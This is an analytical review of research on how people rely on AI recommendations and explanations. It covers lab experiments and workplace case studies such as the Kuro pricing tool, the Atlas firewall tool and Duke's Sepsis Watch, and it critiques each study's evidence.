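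In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether it helps to show people the evidence itself instead of a link to it. They asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those who read the passages.

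People took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanations. A seller with a client on the phone might reasonably prefer the faster option, at least for small contracts. The people who read only the passages never saw ChatGPT's verdict, so the experiment compares evidence with AI advice and does not show how much the evidence would help someone who already has the advice.

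### Accuracy rates and known weak spots

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested the simplest kind of information about a system's limits, its accuracy rate. They used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two are lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, and half the participants learned how many it got right.

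| AI's accuracy | Switched to the AI's guess: not told / told | Change in participants' accuracy: not told / told |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | −5 points / +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | −2 points / +2 points |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | about +10 points / about +10 points |

People who did not know the accuracy expected it to be about 60%, on average. This is a good explanation for why disclosure changed people's behaviour when the AI was worse than they had assumed and made no difference when their assumption was correct.

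The effect on decision quality is less certain than the table suggests. With the worst AI, participants finished at 26% correct without disclosure and 25% with it. The informed group had started roughly six points lower, apparently by chance, so its accuracy fell less. Disclosure helped most clearly with the AI that was 40% accurate, where informed participants finished at 44% and uninformed ones at 38%, a significant difference.

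Participants also knew exactly how many of these five guesses were right, whereas a company can normally report only how a tool did on past cases. Even so, people who knew that the AI was right one time in five, which is worse than picking a contestant at random, switched to its guess on 14% of transcripts.

Users cannot tell from a single rate which recommendations to doubt. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) tested descriptions of the kinds of case in which an AI systematically fails. Accuracy rose in two of three tasks, but not in the third, classifying satellite images. Participants did not consistently correct the failures they had read about. Much of the gain came from their relying more on the AI in cases without a warning.

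So warning people about some cases can make them trust the tool more in others. If the pricing tool displayed "unreliable for clients who changed their budget this year", sellers might accept more of its recommendations for other clients. That would be an improvement only if the tool prices those contracts better than the sellers do.

### Information about the task

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) compared context and explanations directly. Their 180 participants each played a spacecraft commander deciding whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw six charts of the proposed flight path and the AI's recommendation to go ahead or abort. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

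One group received nothing else, and another first saw three screens about the probe's position, the weather and the expected angle of entry. A third group saw a sentence explaining the recommendation, for example that the heating looked risky, and the fourth saw both the screens and the sentence. The group without extra help made the right decision about 70% of the time. The other three averaged about 80%, with no significant differences among them. People who saw only the explanation were slightly more inclined to change their minds to match the AI, while people who saw only the context were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed.

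This result is encouraging for the use of context, but the comparison has problems. The results for the first two groups come from earlier experiments, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to all four groups. People who saw the context screens also saw the AI's assessment of whether conditions were safe, which was always correct, and they may have done better because of that hint.

The third problem, which matters most for the gap thesis, is that the AI had already used the information on the context screens to produce its recommendation. The screens usefully showed inputs that the other groups could not see, but a seller could get the same benefit from a pricing tool that displayed all its inputs. The Mars experiment included no information that the AI lacked, such as a client's spending freeze that nobody had entered in the database.

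### What a colleague decided

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments with a control group and correct answers, both of which the pricing interviews behind the 4W lacked, although the task was much simpler. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some also saw the judgment of another person who had assessed the review without the AI.

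In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and accuracy did not change significantly. In the second, with 516 people, accuracy was significantly lower in two of the four groups that received a second opinion. Attributing the opinion to a person rather than to another AI made no overall difference.

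Participants were no more likely to follow the AI when the peer's second opinion agreed with it, but they followed it less when the peer disagreed, whether or not the AI was right. The second opinion therefore made people more doubtful in general without helping them identify which recommendations to doubt.

Part of the reason may be that some of the peers were often wrong. Lu and colleagues chose them by how often they agreed with the AI, and one set agreed with it on only 30% of reviews. The AI was wrong on five of the 20 reviews, so those peers could have been right on at most 55% of them. A real company would hopefully fill its pricing tool with notes from more reliable sellers.

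The peers also gave no reasons. Of the 4W, participants saw a "what" and a vague "who", but not the "why" that sellers had used to judge whether a colleague's case resembled their own. The experiments are good evidence that strangers' unexplained judgments do not improve decisions on a task where everyone has the same information. They are much weaker evidence about whether judgments from a colleague who knows the client would help.

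### Conformity and copied mistakes

Other experiments suggest that people follow a crowd more readily than they followed these single peers. Li and Aral told some participants that a certain percentage of users had found an AI answer helpful. A computer picked the percentage at random, from 65% to 95% in one condition and from 5% to 35% in the other. It therefore contained no information about the answer, yet people trusted the answer less when the percentage was low. A pricing tool that displayed "90% of your colleagues accepted this" could probably influence sellers in the same way.

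People may also conform to protect themselves. *Would I regret being different?* (2025), an online experiment on attitudes to AI use, identifies the wish to avoid regret as a central reason people imitate others. This fits the security analyst's remark about distributing the risk.

Labelling the source of advice does not seem to protect people much. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 people equivalent suggestions labelled as coming from either an AI or a group of peers. Whether people took notice of a suggestion depended on how good they thought humans and AI were at the task. Once they did, they used both kinds similarly.

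Copying can spread an early mistake even if everyone reasons sensibly. Suppose the pricing tool recommends $100 for a new type of contract, and the price is as likely to be bad as good. Sellers decide one after another whether to accept it. Each seller has a private hunch that is right 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier sellers did but not why. Suppose the price is in fact bad.

1. The first seller has a misleading hunch and accepts.
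2. The second seller also has a misleading hunch and accepts. The chance of two misleading hunches in a row is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.
3. The third seller's hunch is to reject. But two colleagues accepted, and two hunches outweigh one, so the third seller accepts too.
4. The fourth seller sees three acceptances and does the same, as does everyone afterwards.

After ten sales, the screen shows ten acceptances that rest on two bad hunches. Economists call this an information cascade. If the first two sellers disagree, the third has no more to go on than the first did, and a cascade can begin later. This assumes that a seller who is torn follows their own hunch. In the long run, the sellers settle on the wrong decision about 16% of the time.

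| Who decides | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|
| A seller alone | 70% |
| A late seller who copies the others | about 84% |
| A majority of 11 sellers who each decided alone | about 92% |

Copying helps the average seller in this example, so it is hard to argue people out of it. But it wastes most of what the sellers know. When it fails, it fails for everybody at once, and the many earlier acceptances make the mistake look safe.

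Records of outcomes can break the chain, because the third seller would see that the first two clients walked away. But many errors leave no trace. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 chatbot conversations and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When they replaced the chatbot's replies with ones from three current models, the new replies failed far less often, but the vast majority of the failures were still invisible. These were chats rather than workplace decisions, but a sales log also misses some errors, since it does not show what a client would have been willing to pay.

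A company could reduce copying by asking sellers to record their own price before they see anyone else's. Similarly, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent judgements from people and AI improves accuracy. The 11 sellers in the last row of the table do better for the same reason.

### More information on one screen

So far, there is little evidence that combining sources, context or explanations helps people more than showing one alone. In the Mars experiment, people who saw both context and an explanation did no better than people who saw one of them. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, showing passages with explanations reduced overreliance on wrong explanations, but people were no more accurate than with the passages alone.

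When the chatbot Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to its sources reduced users' correct answers from 31.8% to 23.1%. Users also opened the source links slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference was not quite significant. Perhaps a persuasive explanation makes checking seem unnecessary.

Information overload is an obvious possible cause, but not the only one. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same Wikipedia passages that participants could read, so the two together contained little more than the passages did. To find out whether people can use two kinds of information together, an experiment would have to combine information that does not overlap, such as a breakdown of the price and a note about the client's spending freeze. Extra information does seem to add some burden, since mental demand in the Mars experiment was higher with any kind of extra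 information than with none. Ha and colleagues found that more information about the AI's suggestions neither increased nor reduced overreliance when people searched social media posts for signs of an epidemic.

One remedy is to let people ask for information when they want it. Lu and colleagues tried this in their third experiment, in which 336 people could click a button to see a peer's verdict. Across everyone who had the button, overreliance fell and underreliance rose as before, but decisions no longer took extra time. The researchers then compared people who had used the button at least once with similar people in the control group. Among those who used it, overreliance fell without a rise in underreliance, but only when the peers mostly agreed with the AI. This second result is promising but fragile, because it depends on choosing the right people to compare.

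The training-data study suggests that people may be more likely to ask for descriptions of the training data when the stakes are high. All 27 participants wanted these descriptions to be available for high-stakes systems such as those used in bail decisions, while 22 thought them unnecessary for systems such as video recommendations.

### The missing experiment

A test of the gap thesis should compare people who see only a model explanation with people who also see context. Adding a group that sees only context and a group that sees neither would show the separate effect of each.

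| Group | What people see besides the recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing |
| B | A model explanation |
| C | Contextual information |
| D | Both |

If the score is decision quality, C minus A measures the value of context alone. D minus B measures what context adds to a model explanation, and it should be positive when the context matters if the gap thesis is right. D minus C measures what the model explanation adds once users have the context. If that difference is close to zero, a company might do better to show the explanations only to its developers.

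The experiments would have to include both right and wrong recommendations, because otherwise context that makes people generally more sceptical could be mistaken for an improvement. Some cases should also include irrelevant context, to test whether it distracts people.

Such an experiment needs about 1,250 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% correct at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the same people make many of the decisions. The fact-checking experiment had 320 per group, and Theta's users made 616 with each combination. A finding of "no significant difference" in these studies therefore doesn't show that there was no difference.

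Four of the experiments have some of the right parts:

| Experiment | Explanation | Added information | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Facts supporting the answer | Links to web pages | Does not explain the model |
| Srivastava and Feigh | A sentence about the AI's reasons | Conditions for the landing | No random assignment to all four groups; the AI already used the added information |
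| Si and colleagues | Facts supporting the answer | Wikipedia passages | People with only the passages saw no recommendation |
| Lu and colleagues | None | A peer's verdict | No groups with an explanation; peers gave no reasons |

The Theta experiment comes closest in design, because all participants saw all four combinations and the researchers scored their answers. The Mars experiment was meant to compare context with explanations of the AI's recommendation, so it comes closest in subject. Neither includes the age of the data, colleagues' reasons or who is responsible for a mistake, which make up much of what people asked for in interviews.

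Fraud detection would suit the full test because past transactions have known outcomes and professional analysts have already taken part in the Feedzai experiment. Researchers would have to add what that experiment left out, such as notes that colleagues wrote about the same customer before anyone knew the outcome.

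## Case reports from sales, mental health care and cybersecurity

Laboratory tasks leave out much of the context around a recommendation at work, such as the rules for overriding it and the manager who will ask about it afterwards. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha et al., 2023) describes three projects that had this context: a pricing tool for sellers, a prototype for mental health clinicians and a firewall tool for security analysts. At least one of the researchers worked on each project. The team developed a framework from the sales and mental health cases, then tried it on the firewall tool. The names of the companies, tools and employees are pseudonyms.

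### Kuro, a pricing tool that sellers ignored

SalesCorp, a Fortune 100 technology company, spent $5 million on Kuro, an AI system that recommends prices for hardware, software and cloud services. A typical sale is worth between $500,000 and $2 million, so a price above the client's budget can lose the company a lot of money and future business. The company introduced Kuro to its sellers as a "virtual experienced peer" and claimed that it drew on more than 50,000 data points.

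Kuro was 90% accurate, showed the top three features behind each price and gave a confidence level from 0 to 100%. But only 10% of sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. Ehsan and colleagues don't explain what counts as an accurate price. If it means a price close to those of past deals, Kuro could be 90% accurate and still repeat the company's old pricing mistakes.

SalesCorp recruited one of the authors, who worked with the company for a year. Interviews and workshops showed that new and experienced sellers ignored Kuro for nearly opposite reasons. New sellers saw the expensive system as "godlike". They tended to trust it too much and felt they had no right to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better. A campaign to increase trust in Kuro might have persuaded some experienced sellers to use it, but it would have made the new sellers'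 problem worse.

The explanations didn't tell sellers what to do. One seller, looking at Kuro's confidence level, asked, "Confidence with respect to what?"

Disagreeing with Kuro also meant extra work, because overriding a price led to audits and escalations to more senior staff. New sellers did not even know how far they could acceptably depart from the recommended price. A better explanation of the price would not have solved either problem. To use invented numbers, if an override takes three hours of paperwork and a seller expects to disagree with Kuro one time in four, consulting Kuro adds an average of 45 minutes per deal compared with ignoring it.

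A team of about five sellers of different ranks typically served each client, and many sellers walked over to a colleague's desk to discuss a price. Kuro's designers had assumed that one person would work with one AI. Sellers also saw the technical staff as "invaders" who wanted to automate their jobs, which made it harder for the two groups to work together.

Sellers most wanted to see how others had acted on Kuro's recommendations. A junior seller, for example, wanted to know what a senior one had done and why. The researchers tested this idea before asking for any engineering work by having sellers pin a shared online spreadsheet in their chat channel. For every borderline recommendation, sellers entered its ID, whether they had accepted or rejected it, and a tweet-length reason.

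The spreadsheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and sellers began marking useful comments with a "+1". Use of Kuro rose from 10% to 42%, even though sellers had to interrupt their normal work to fill in the spreadsheet. The company then built the 4W (who did what, when and why) into Kuro, next to the recommended price and the model explanation, and use reached 87%. Sellers said they understood Kuro better now that they could see its recommendations alongside human decisions.

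Part of the first increase may be automatic, because sellers have to look at a recommendation before recording what they did with it. But they made 400 entries in a week, which suggests that they saw some value in the feature, unless their managers told them to make the entries. The interviews also suggest that sellers valued it.

### A prototype for mental health clinicians

*Designing a Clinician-Facing Tool for Using Insights From Patients' Social Media Activity* (Yoo, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2020) describes the design of a tool that would summarise a mental health patient's social media activity. Four clinical researchers and three specialists in human-computer interaction met by video every two weeks for six months to design it. They started with cards that tracked treatment goals and ended with a plain-text summary of what had changed since the last visit, because this fitted better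 into clinicians' work.

In *Clinician Perspectives on Using Computational Mental Health Insights From Patients’ Social Media*, Yoo, Ernala and colleagues (2021) then built a prototype with Facebook data from eight consenting patients with mood disorders. Machine learning models labelled posts that suggested depression (82% accuracy) or suicidal thoughts (91%). The prototype also counted posts made between midnight and 5 a.m. as a possible sign of insomnia. Clinicians saw these results next to questions from standard assessments, such as how the patient had been sleeping, and could click a button to see how the software had calculated each result.

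The researchers demonstrated the prototype to 15 clinicians, 13 of whom later joined focus groups. The clinicians thought it could help them notice changes that a patient had forgotten or played down. They wanted to know how the algorithms worked and when they failed, but they also doubted the validity of the data. One wondered whether a post about listening to "dark music" would count as a sign of low mood. Another pointed out that people take breaks from Facebook. Patients might also post differently once they knew that their clinician could see the results. Even a complete explanation of the model would not show how well a patient's posts reflect their life.

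The clinicians worried about liability too. One psychiatrist asked "are you responsible" if a patient posts about suicide between appointments and the clinician could have seen it. The researchers meant clinicians to use the tool only during appointments, but participants feared that patients who shared their data would expect help at all hours. The psychiatrist said they would feel more comfortable using the tool in a large hospital with legal experts than in a private clinic. Kuro's sellers faced a burden when they rejected a recommendation, whereas these clinicians feared that just having access to an output could oblige them to act. A hospital could address this by setting a rule for who checks the output and when.

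Ehsan and colleagues also describe a teamwork problem: if a therapist sees that a patient's symptoms are getting worse but the psychiatrist did not use this information, the therapist needs to know why. The researchers suggest adding the AI's findings to health records and showing how each clinician acted on them. These are only proposals, so the case is evidence that clinicians need contextual information, but not that providing it works.

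### Six places to look for the gap

The framework came mainly from two workshops at SalesCorp, each with 28 participants. The researchers introduced Ackerman's idea of the sociotechnical gap and asked four teams to list what mattered technically and socially. The teams listed seven technical topics and 12 social ones, decided that 19 were too many to be useful, and merged them into three technical and three social topics.

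| Side | Block | What a team tries to find out | Example of a starter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data | Where the data came from and what they can show | How did the company collect the data? |
| Technical | Model | What the model can and cannot do | How did its developers evaluate it? |
| Technical | Explanations | How the system produces explanations, and what type | Has anyone evaluated the explanations? |
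| Social | Trust | How far users trust the AI, and whether they should | Where does trust break down, and why? |
| Social | Actionability | What users need in order to act on an explanation | What stops users from taking informed action? |
| Social | Values | How the organisation's priorities fit individuals' expectations | Who is accountable for which part of the work? |

At the second workshop, the researchers proposed new questionnaires for each block. Participants objected because the company already had documentation that nobody was fully using. So they took a few starter questions from existing guidelines instead, including datasheets and model cards, standard documents that describe a dataset or a model. Even existing forms could be too long. The team working on Kuro used only part of a 36-item fact sheet, which one developer called "too much trouble for too little value".

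Outside vendors had supplied some of Kuro's decision mechanisms, so the team could not complete the model's documentation. The blank answers were also informative, because they showed SalesCorp what it did not know about a tool it expected its sellers to follow.

The workshop participants were engineers, data scientists, product managers, user researchers, executives and managers responsible for AI ethics. None was a seller. Sellers gave interviews and helped to design the 4W display, but the people who chose the six blocks mostly build and manage such systems. This may be why the blocks are so broad. "Actionability" covers both a seller who doesn't understand a confidence level and one who is unwilling to go through an audit, although the first needs an explanation and the second a change in company policy.

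A team starts with the block closest to its problem and establishes a "baseline understanding". It can then visit the other blocks in any order and return to earlier ones with what it has learned, which produces an "updated understanding". Either stage can produce design recommendations. The team stops when further visits reveal nothing new.

### Atlas and the fired analyst

SecureCorp, a Fortune 500 cybersecurity company, spent $10 million on Atlas, an AI system that helps analysts manage firewalls. A firewall controls which traffic can pass through a network's numbered openings, called ports. Organisations often forget to close ports they no longer need, and attackers can get in through them. The stakes are high because SecureCorp's clients are mainly banks. Atlas was 92% accurate, but only about 2% of the workforce used it.

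The researchers spent a year and a half on the project. They shadowed ten analysts for two weeks and found that the analysts were uncomfortable acting on Atlas's explanations, so the researchers began with the actionability block.

1. *Actionability.* In interviews, analysts said that they felt vulnerable and cut off from their colleagues. They all knew the story of Julie, an analyst who lost her job after following Atlas's mistaken recommendation to close some ports.
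2. *Trust.* An analyst called Simon asked why he should trust something with "no skin in the game" when his own neck was on the line. Analysts also knew little about the technology behind Atlas.
3. *Data, model and explanations.* The company had originally collected the data for compliance purposes and had barely documented how it processed them. The model belonged to a vendor, so SecureCorp's own data scientists could not inspect it. Atlas's explanations covered individual predictions, and the method behind them did not need access to the inside of the model.
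4. *Values.* Discussions with managers, human resources staff, auditors and analysts confirmed that the organisation placed liability for the AI's mistakes on the analyst.
5. *Data and model again.* The auditors corrected an earlier finding. The company could update the data every year, not just every three years as the team had believed. They also warned that the missing documentation was a compliance risk. When the company's leaders learned that their staff could not inspect the model, they renegotiated the vendor's contract to reduce the liability on analysts.
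6. *Trust and actionability again.* The researchers told the analysts what they had found. Knowing when the data were last updated helped analysts judge how far to rely on Atlas for the latest threats, and the new contract came as a relief. The researchers then worked with them on a display of colleagues' past decisions.

The analysts' caution makes sense. If 92% accuracy means 92 of every 100 recommendations are right, an analyst who follows 100 of them should expect about eight mistakes, and a single incident was enough to end Julie's job. Closing a port that someone needs can cause an immediate, obvious problem, while an unnecessary open port may go unnoticed for years. An analyst who fears blame therefore has a reason to leave ports open, even if this makes the bank less safe.

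The renegotiated contract is the best argument for moving between blocks. Analysts knew that they carried the liability, and data scientists knew that the model was closed, but only the company's leaders could change the contract. An explanation on the analyst's screen could not have brought these facts together. But Ehsan and colleagues do not give the new terms, and a contract with a vendor mainly settles which company pays for a mistake. SecureCorp's own disciplinary rules determine whether it would fire the next analyst in Julie's position. The company did revise its training to cover the new contract, aiming to spare new analysts what happened to Julie.

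The analysts adapted the 4W to their work:

- "Who" gave a colleague's years of experience. Analysts voted against showing names, to protect privacy.
- "What" gave the decision and whether it had removed the threat.
- "When" gave the date of the decision and details such as the last data update.
- "Why" followed a standard template.

Leaving out names makes the display less useful as a way to monitor staff, but analysts also cannot use it to find the colleague who made a decision and ask about it.

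SecureCorp added this display and launched an educational campaign led by its analysts. Within a month, 93% of the analysts were using Atlas, and use averaged 94% over the next four months. They reported that Atlas had become easier to understand, although the vendor's model was as closed as before.

### What participants made of the framework

The researchers then held a two-day workshop to learn whether people at SecureCorp found the framework useful. The 23 participants included engineers, data scientists, user researchers, product managers, compliance officers and executives. The participant list contains no security analysts, so the workshop evaluated the framework as an aid for people who run AI projects.

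Most of the feedback was positive. Participants said the process had exposed blind spots, for example in how the company assigned accountability, and had improved relations between departments. Some engineers were relieved that they no longer had to deal with explainability alone. One admitted having thought of XAI only as algorithmic transparency, but now saw a need to know where the data came from and what the model could not do, to help users decide when to rely on an explanation.

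Participants mainly complained that nobody owned the framework's blocks, even though the framework is meant to reveal unclear accountability. Those from the policy and responsible AI teams feared that departments would pass problems around like a "hot potato". Participants did not want the framework to assign ownership in advance, because problems differ. They suggested that teams share blocks, agree on responsibilities before they start, and call in senior managers if they disagree.

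They also proposed assigning accountability for each block to the group that would lose most if something went wrong in it. This would have worked badly for Atlas's model, because the analysts had the most to lose from its mistakes but could not inspect the model, replace it or renegotiate the contract. A better rule might give each block one owner who has the authority to make changes and must answer to those who bear the risk.

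The other complaint was that it took time to persuade people to take part. Data scientists and developers initially could not see why anyone else should join discussions of the model. Participants suggested an opening meeting to explain what each team would gain from the process and what they would all lose by not cooperating.

Participants may have been reluctant to criticise because the researchers ran both the project and the workshop. Their praise also came after the project had succeeded, with use rising from 2% to 93%, and they would probably have praised almost any method that led to that result.

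### Explaining the rise in use

| Tool and stage | Share using the tool | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuro at the start | 10% | |
| Kuro with the spreadsheet | 42% | Sellers recorded and read one another's decisions |
| Kuro with the built-in display | 87% | Colleagues' decisions appeared beside the recommendation |
| Atlas at the start | 2% | |
| Atlas after one month | 93% | Colleagues' decisions, details of data updates, a new vendor contract, revised training and an educational campaign |
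| Atlas over the next four months | 94% on average | |

Changes this large are unlikely to be random variation in companies of this size, but their cause is less clear. Kuro's spreadsheet provides the clearest evidence for social transparency, because it is the only new feature that Ehsan and colleagues report at that stage. But the sellers had recently told researchers why they disliked Kuro, and knowing that someone was paying attention may have made them more willing to try it.

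With Atlas, several changes came at once. Analysts had said they were afraid of being blamed, so the new contract and training might have raised use considerably even without the display. The leaders' support for the campaign may also have signalled that the company now expected everyone to use Atlas. The four months of follow-up make it less likely that the increase came only from curiosity about a new feature, but they do not distinguish between the other explanations.

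Neither company had a control group. SalesCorp's sellers worked in teams, so it could fairly easily have given the display to a random half of the teams for three months and compared them with the rest. Without such a comparison, we also can't tell how much use would have recovered anyway. Both tools were doing so badly that their companies had strong reasons to promote them in other ways.

The team also had a stake in the result, because some of its members had earlier introduced social transparency to XAI and their framework recommends it as the way to explore actionability. Once the team had classified Atlas's problem under actionability, it was likely to end up with a 4W display. The analysts did say they felt isolated, so the remedy fits the complaint, but the case does not independently show that they needed this particular remedy.

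The largest gap in the evidence is that the figures measure engagement, which is a poor measure of decision quality. Suppose 100 analysts each receive 100 recommendations from a tool that is right 92% of the time, and those who use it accept every recommendation. Two users would accept 184 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, while 93 users would accept 8,556 right and 744 wrong. Whether wider use makes the bank safer depends on how analysts would have handled the same ports without the tool, and on how much harm each type of mistake does.

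Both companies could probably have collected more useful data. SalesCorp must know which deals it closed and at what price, so it could have compared profits before and after the change. SecureCorp could have checked a sample of firewalls for needed ports that analysts had closed and unneeded ones they had left open. Ehsan and colleagues report that the display "appropriately calibrated" analysts' trust, but they base this on what analysts told them. To measure calibration, they would have needed to compare how often analysts accepted correct and incorrect recommendations.

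*Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) makes the bolder claim that social context can help people make better decisions with AI. But its evidence is the earlier interview study, in which there was no correct price, and it illustrates the claim with the same fictional sale.

The cases show convincingly that people may ignore an accurate AI tool for reasons that an explanation of its model does not address. Sellers wanted to avoid audits, and analysts did not want to end up like Julie. The cases also show that use of a tool can rise sharply without a better explanation of the model. But a company that wants better prices or safer firewalls still has to measure those outcomes directly.

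### Understanding the gap instead of filling it

Ehsan and colleagues anticipate some of these objections by limiting what they claim for the framework. They call it "generative, not normative", meaning that it should help people ask questions and come up with ideas without prescribing a correct procedure. Since Ackerman's gap may never close, they want to replace "gap filling" with "gap understanding". They consider the 4W display one of Ackerman's first-order approximations. They describe their work as a first step and call for applications in more fields, including cases where developers and users belong to different organisations.

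They also expect the framework's social side to matter more when many people work together. Someone who uses an AI system alone may get much less out of a display of colleagues' decisions. A more complex system or organisation may need several rounds through the blocks. High stakes require more care with workplace politics. At SecureCorp, for example, the researchers had to avoid making any one group feel blamed for what had happened to Julie.

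This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a universal recipe, but evidence is still needed, because a company can test whether a method improves understanding. It could give two teams the same failing tool, let only one use the six blocks, and ask independent reviewers to judge which problems each team found. The team without the framework might do quite well, because Julie's story was notorious at SecureCorp and any consultant who spent two weeks with the analysts would probably have heard it. The framework's advantage, if it has one, is more likely to come from connecting that story to the vendor's contract and the missing documentation.

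Afroogh and colleagues, who want to replace post hoc explanations with expert verification, cite Kuro to support their position. They argue that this technically strong system, with 90% accuracy but 10% engagement, failed "catastrophically" because its makers overlooked social factors. They accept that "gap understanding" may help people map such tensions more systematically, but doubt it can fix XAI's underlying problems.

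The cases support the paper's narrow point about explanations, since use of Atlas rose to 93% even though nobody made its explanations more faithful to the vendor's model. But Kuro is weaker evidence of a catastrophe than the paper suggests. Low use wasted much of a $5 million investment, but there is no evidence that sellers set worse prices without Kuro than they would have with it.

### Related work by other teams

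*Sociotechnical Challenge Modeling*, by Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, describes a similar workshop method for healthcare and social welfare. The method uses 11 cards, each describing a problem that can arise when an organisation introduces machine learning, such as disrupted workflows, extra work or predictions that don't match what staff need. Participants choose the problems most relevant to their own tool and then plan countermeasures.

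Twenty-six practitioners from two British organisations tried the method on real projects. Unlike the SecureCorp workshop, these sessions included frontline staff. Participants found that the cards helped them see how the tools and their organisations' practices depended on each other. But they found the list of ready-made countermeasures too prescriptive, and the researchers revised it to leave more room for new ideas. SecureCorp's participants had wanted more guidance, so it may be hard to design a method that is both specific enough to act on and flexible enough to fit each organisation.

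Reinmund and colleagues also point out that researchers often evaluate such methods only by logical argument or illustrative cases, and tend to ask whether a method is easy to use rather than whether it works. Their own study tested the method in two organisations against four stated goals, but it measured how useful practitioners thought the method was, not whether the AI tools or the decisions made with them improved.

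*Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, 2025) examines three other AI projects in which people had to manage a system they could not fully understand. It models the gap differently, as mismatches in knowledge between the AI model, its users and the reality of their field, and identifies three sociotechnical mechanisms for reducing them.

The city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to select welfare recipients for re-examination, and in 2019 the model triggered 22% of the city's fraud investigations. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct the whole system, from data collection to officials' decisions. Using methods from system safety, which studies how accidents arise from the interaction of people, rules and machines, they identified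 five types of hazard. They then considered whether XAI could have prevented each one, under the most optimistic assumptions about how well it would work.

They conclude that XAI could often address only a small fraction of the hazards, and that several major ones would have remained even with a model that people could read directly. For example, officials themselves had chosen many of the past cases in the training data, so some groups were probably overrepresented before anyone built a model. With a readable model, investigators might have seen that it gave weight to a particular characteristic, but to understand why, they would still have needed to know how the city had chosen those cases.

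This analysis is stronger because the researchers were not defending a remedy of their own. It is weaker because they could only reason about what explanations might have done. Rotterdam had already abandoned the model in 2021, so nobody could test explanations in use. The city's auditors had also found that the welfare department never clearly assigned responsibility for the complete system. SecureCorp's staff later made a similar complaint, that nobody was responsible for the blocks.

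## Field studies in hospitals, public services and industry

The Rotterdam study relied on public documents, but other researchers have visited workplaces where people were using or testing an AI tool. Four of these field studies help explain what leads people to act on an AI's output and what stops them.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes an alert system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina followed radiologists for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues visited a child abuse and neglect hotline for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) discusses two manufacturers that use software to predict when machines will need maintenance.

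| Study | Setting | Method | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendak and colleagues | Emergency department at Duke University's hospital | 27 interviews and over 30 hours of observation during a 2.5-year project | None |
| Lebovitz and colleagues | Three radiology departments in a large American hospital | Over 500 hours of observation in ten months, covering 40 radiologists, and 33 interviews | None |
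| Kawakami and colleagues | Hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | About 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with 13 workers, on two visits within two weeks | None |
| Herrmann | A German car manufacturer and a pump manufacturer | Interviews and group discussions, including four in-depth interviews at the car manufacturer | Worked out by colleagues |

All this fieldwork dates from 2023 or earlier, so the models are older than the ones people use today. Users in the hospital and hotline studies did not have a good explanation of the model, so these studies show how people manage without one but can't show whether one would have helped.

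### Sepsis Watch

At Duke's hospital, about one in five admitted patients developed sepsis, and about one in ten of those died during their stay. An earlier warning system had failed. It produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

Its successor, Sepsis Watch, went into use on 5 November 2018, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch*, a staff member's account of the project. It works like this:

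1. Every hour, a deep learning model calculates a risk score for each adult patient.
2. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the results on an iPad. Patients with a score above 60% appear in red, and those who already meet the criteria for sepsis appear in black.
3. The nurse phones the emergency physician responsible for the patient.
4. The physician decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis. If so, the nurse uses the app to track the treatment until it is complete.

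The developers deliberately did not try to explain the model's scores. Hospitals treat sepsis in a standard way whatever its cause, and experts often disagree about who has it. The developers instead built trust by training the model on the hospital's own data, comparing it with other ways of detecting sepsis, presenting its successes and failures at staff meetings, and running it silently for three months before launch. They also registered a clinical trial, set targets and discussed switching the system off if it missed them. In a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, they warned staff that the model does not explain high scores and that nobody had tested it on patients in intensive care.

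Sepsis Watch is strong evidence that professionals can act on an AI's output without an explanation of the model. It also complicates the gap thesis. Validation results and warnings about limits are contextual information, but the physicians who made the decisions did not see the app. A nurse phoned them with a risk category. People elsewhere in the hospital had already done much of the work of judging the system.

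This arrangement probably worked because an alert committed the physician to very little, as they could examine the patient before deciding what to do. Only 20% of the alerts above the 60% threshold were correct, so local validation had not made individual alerts reliable.

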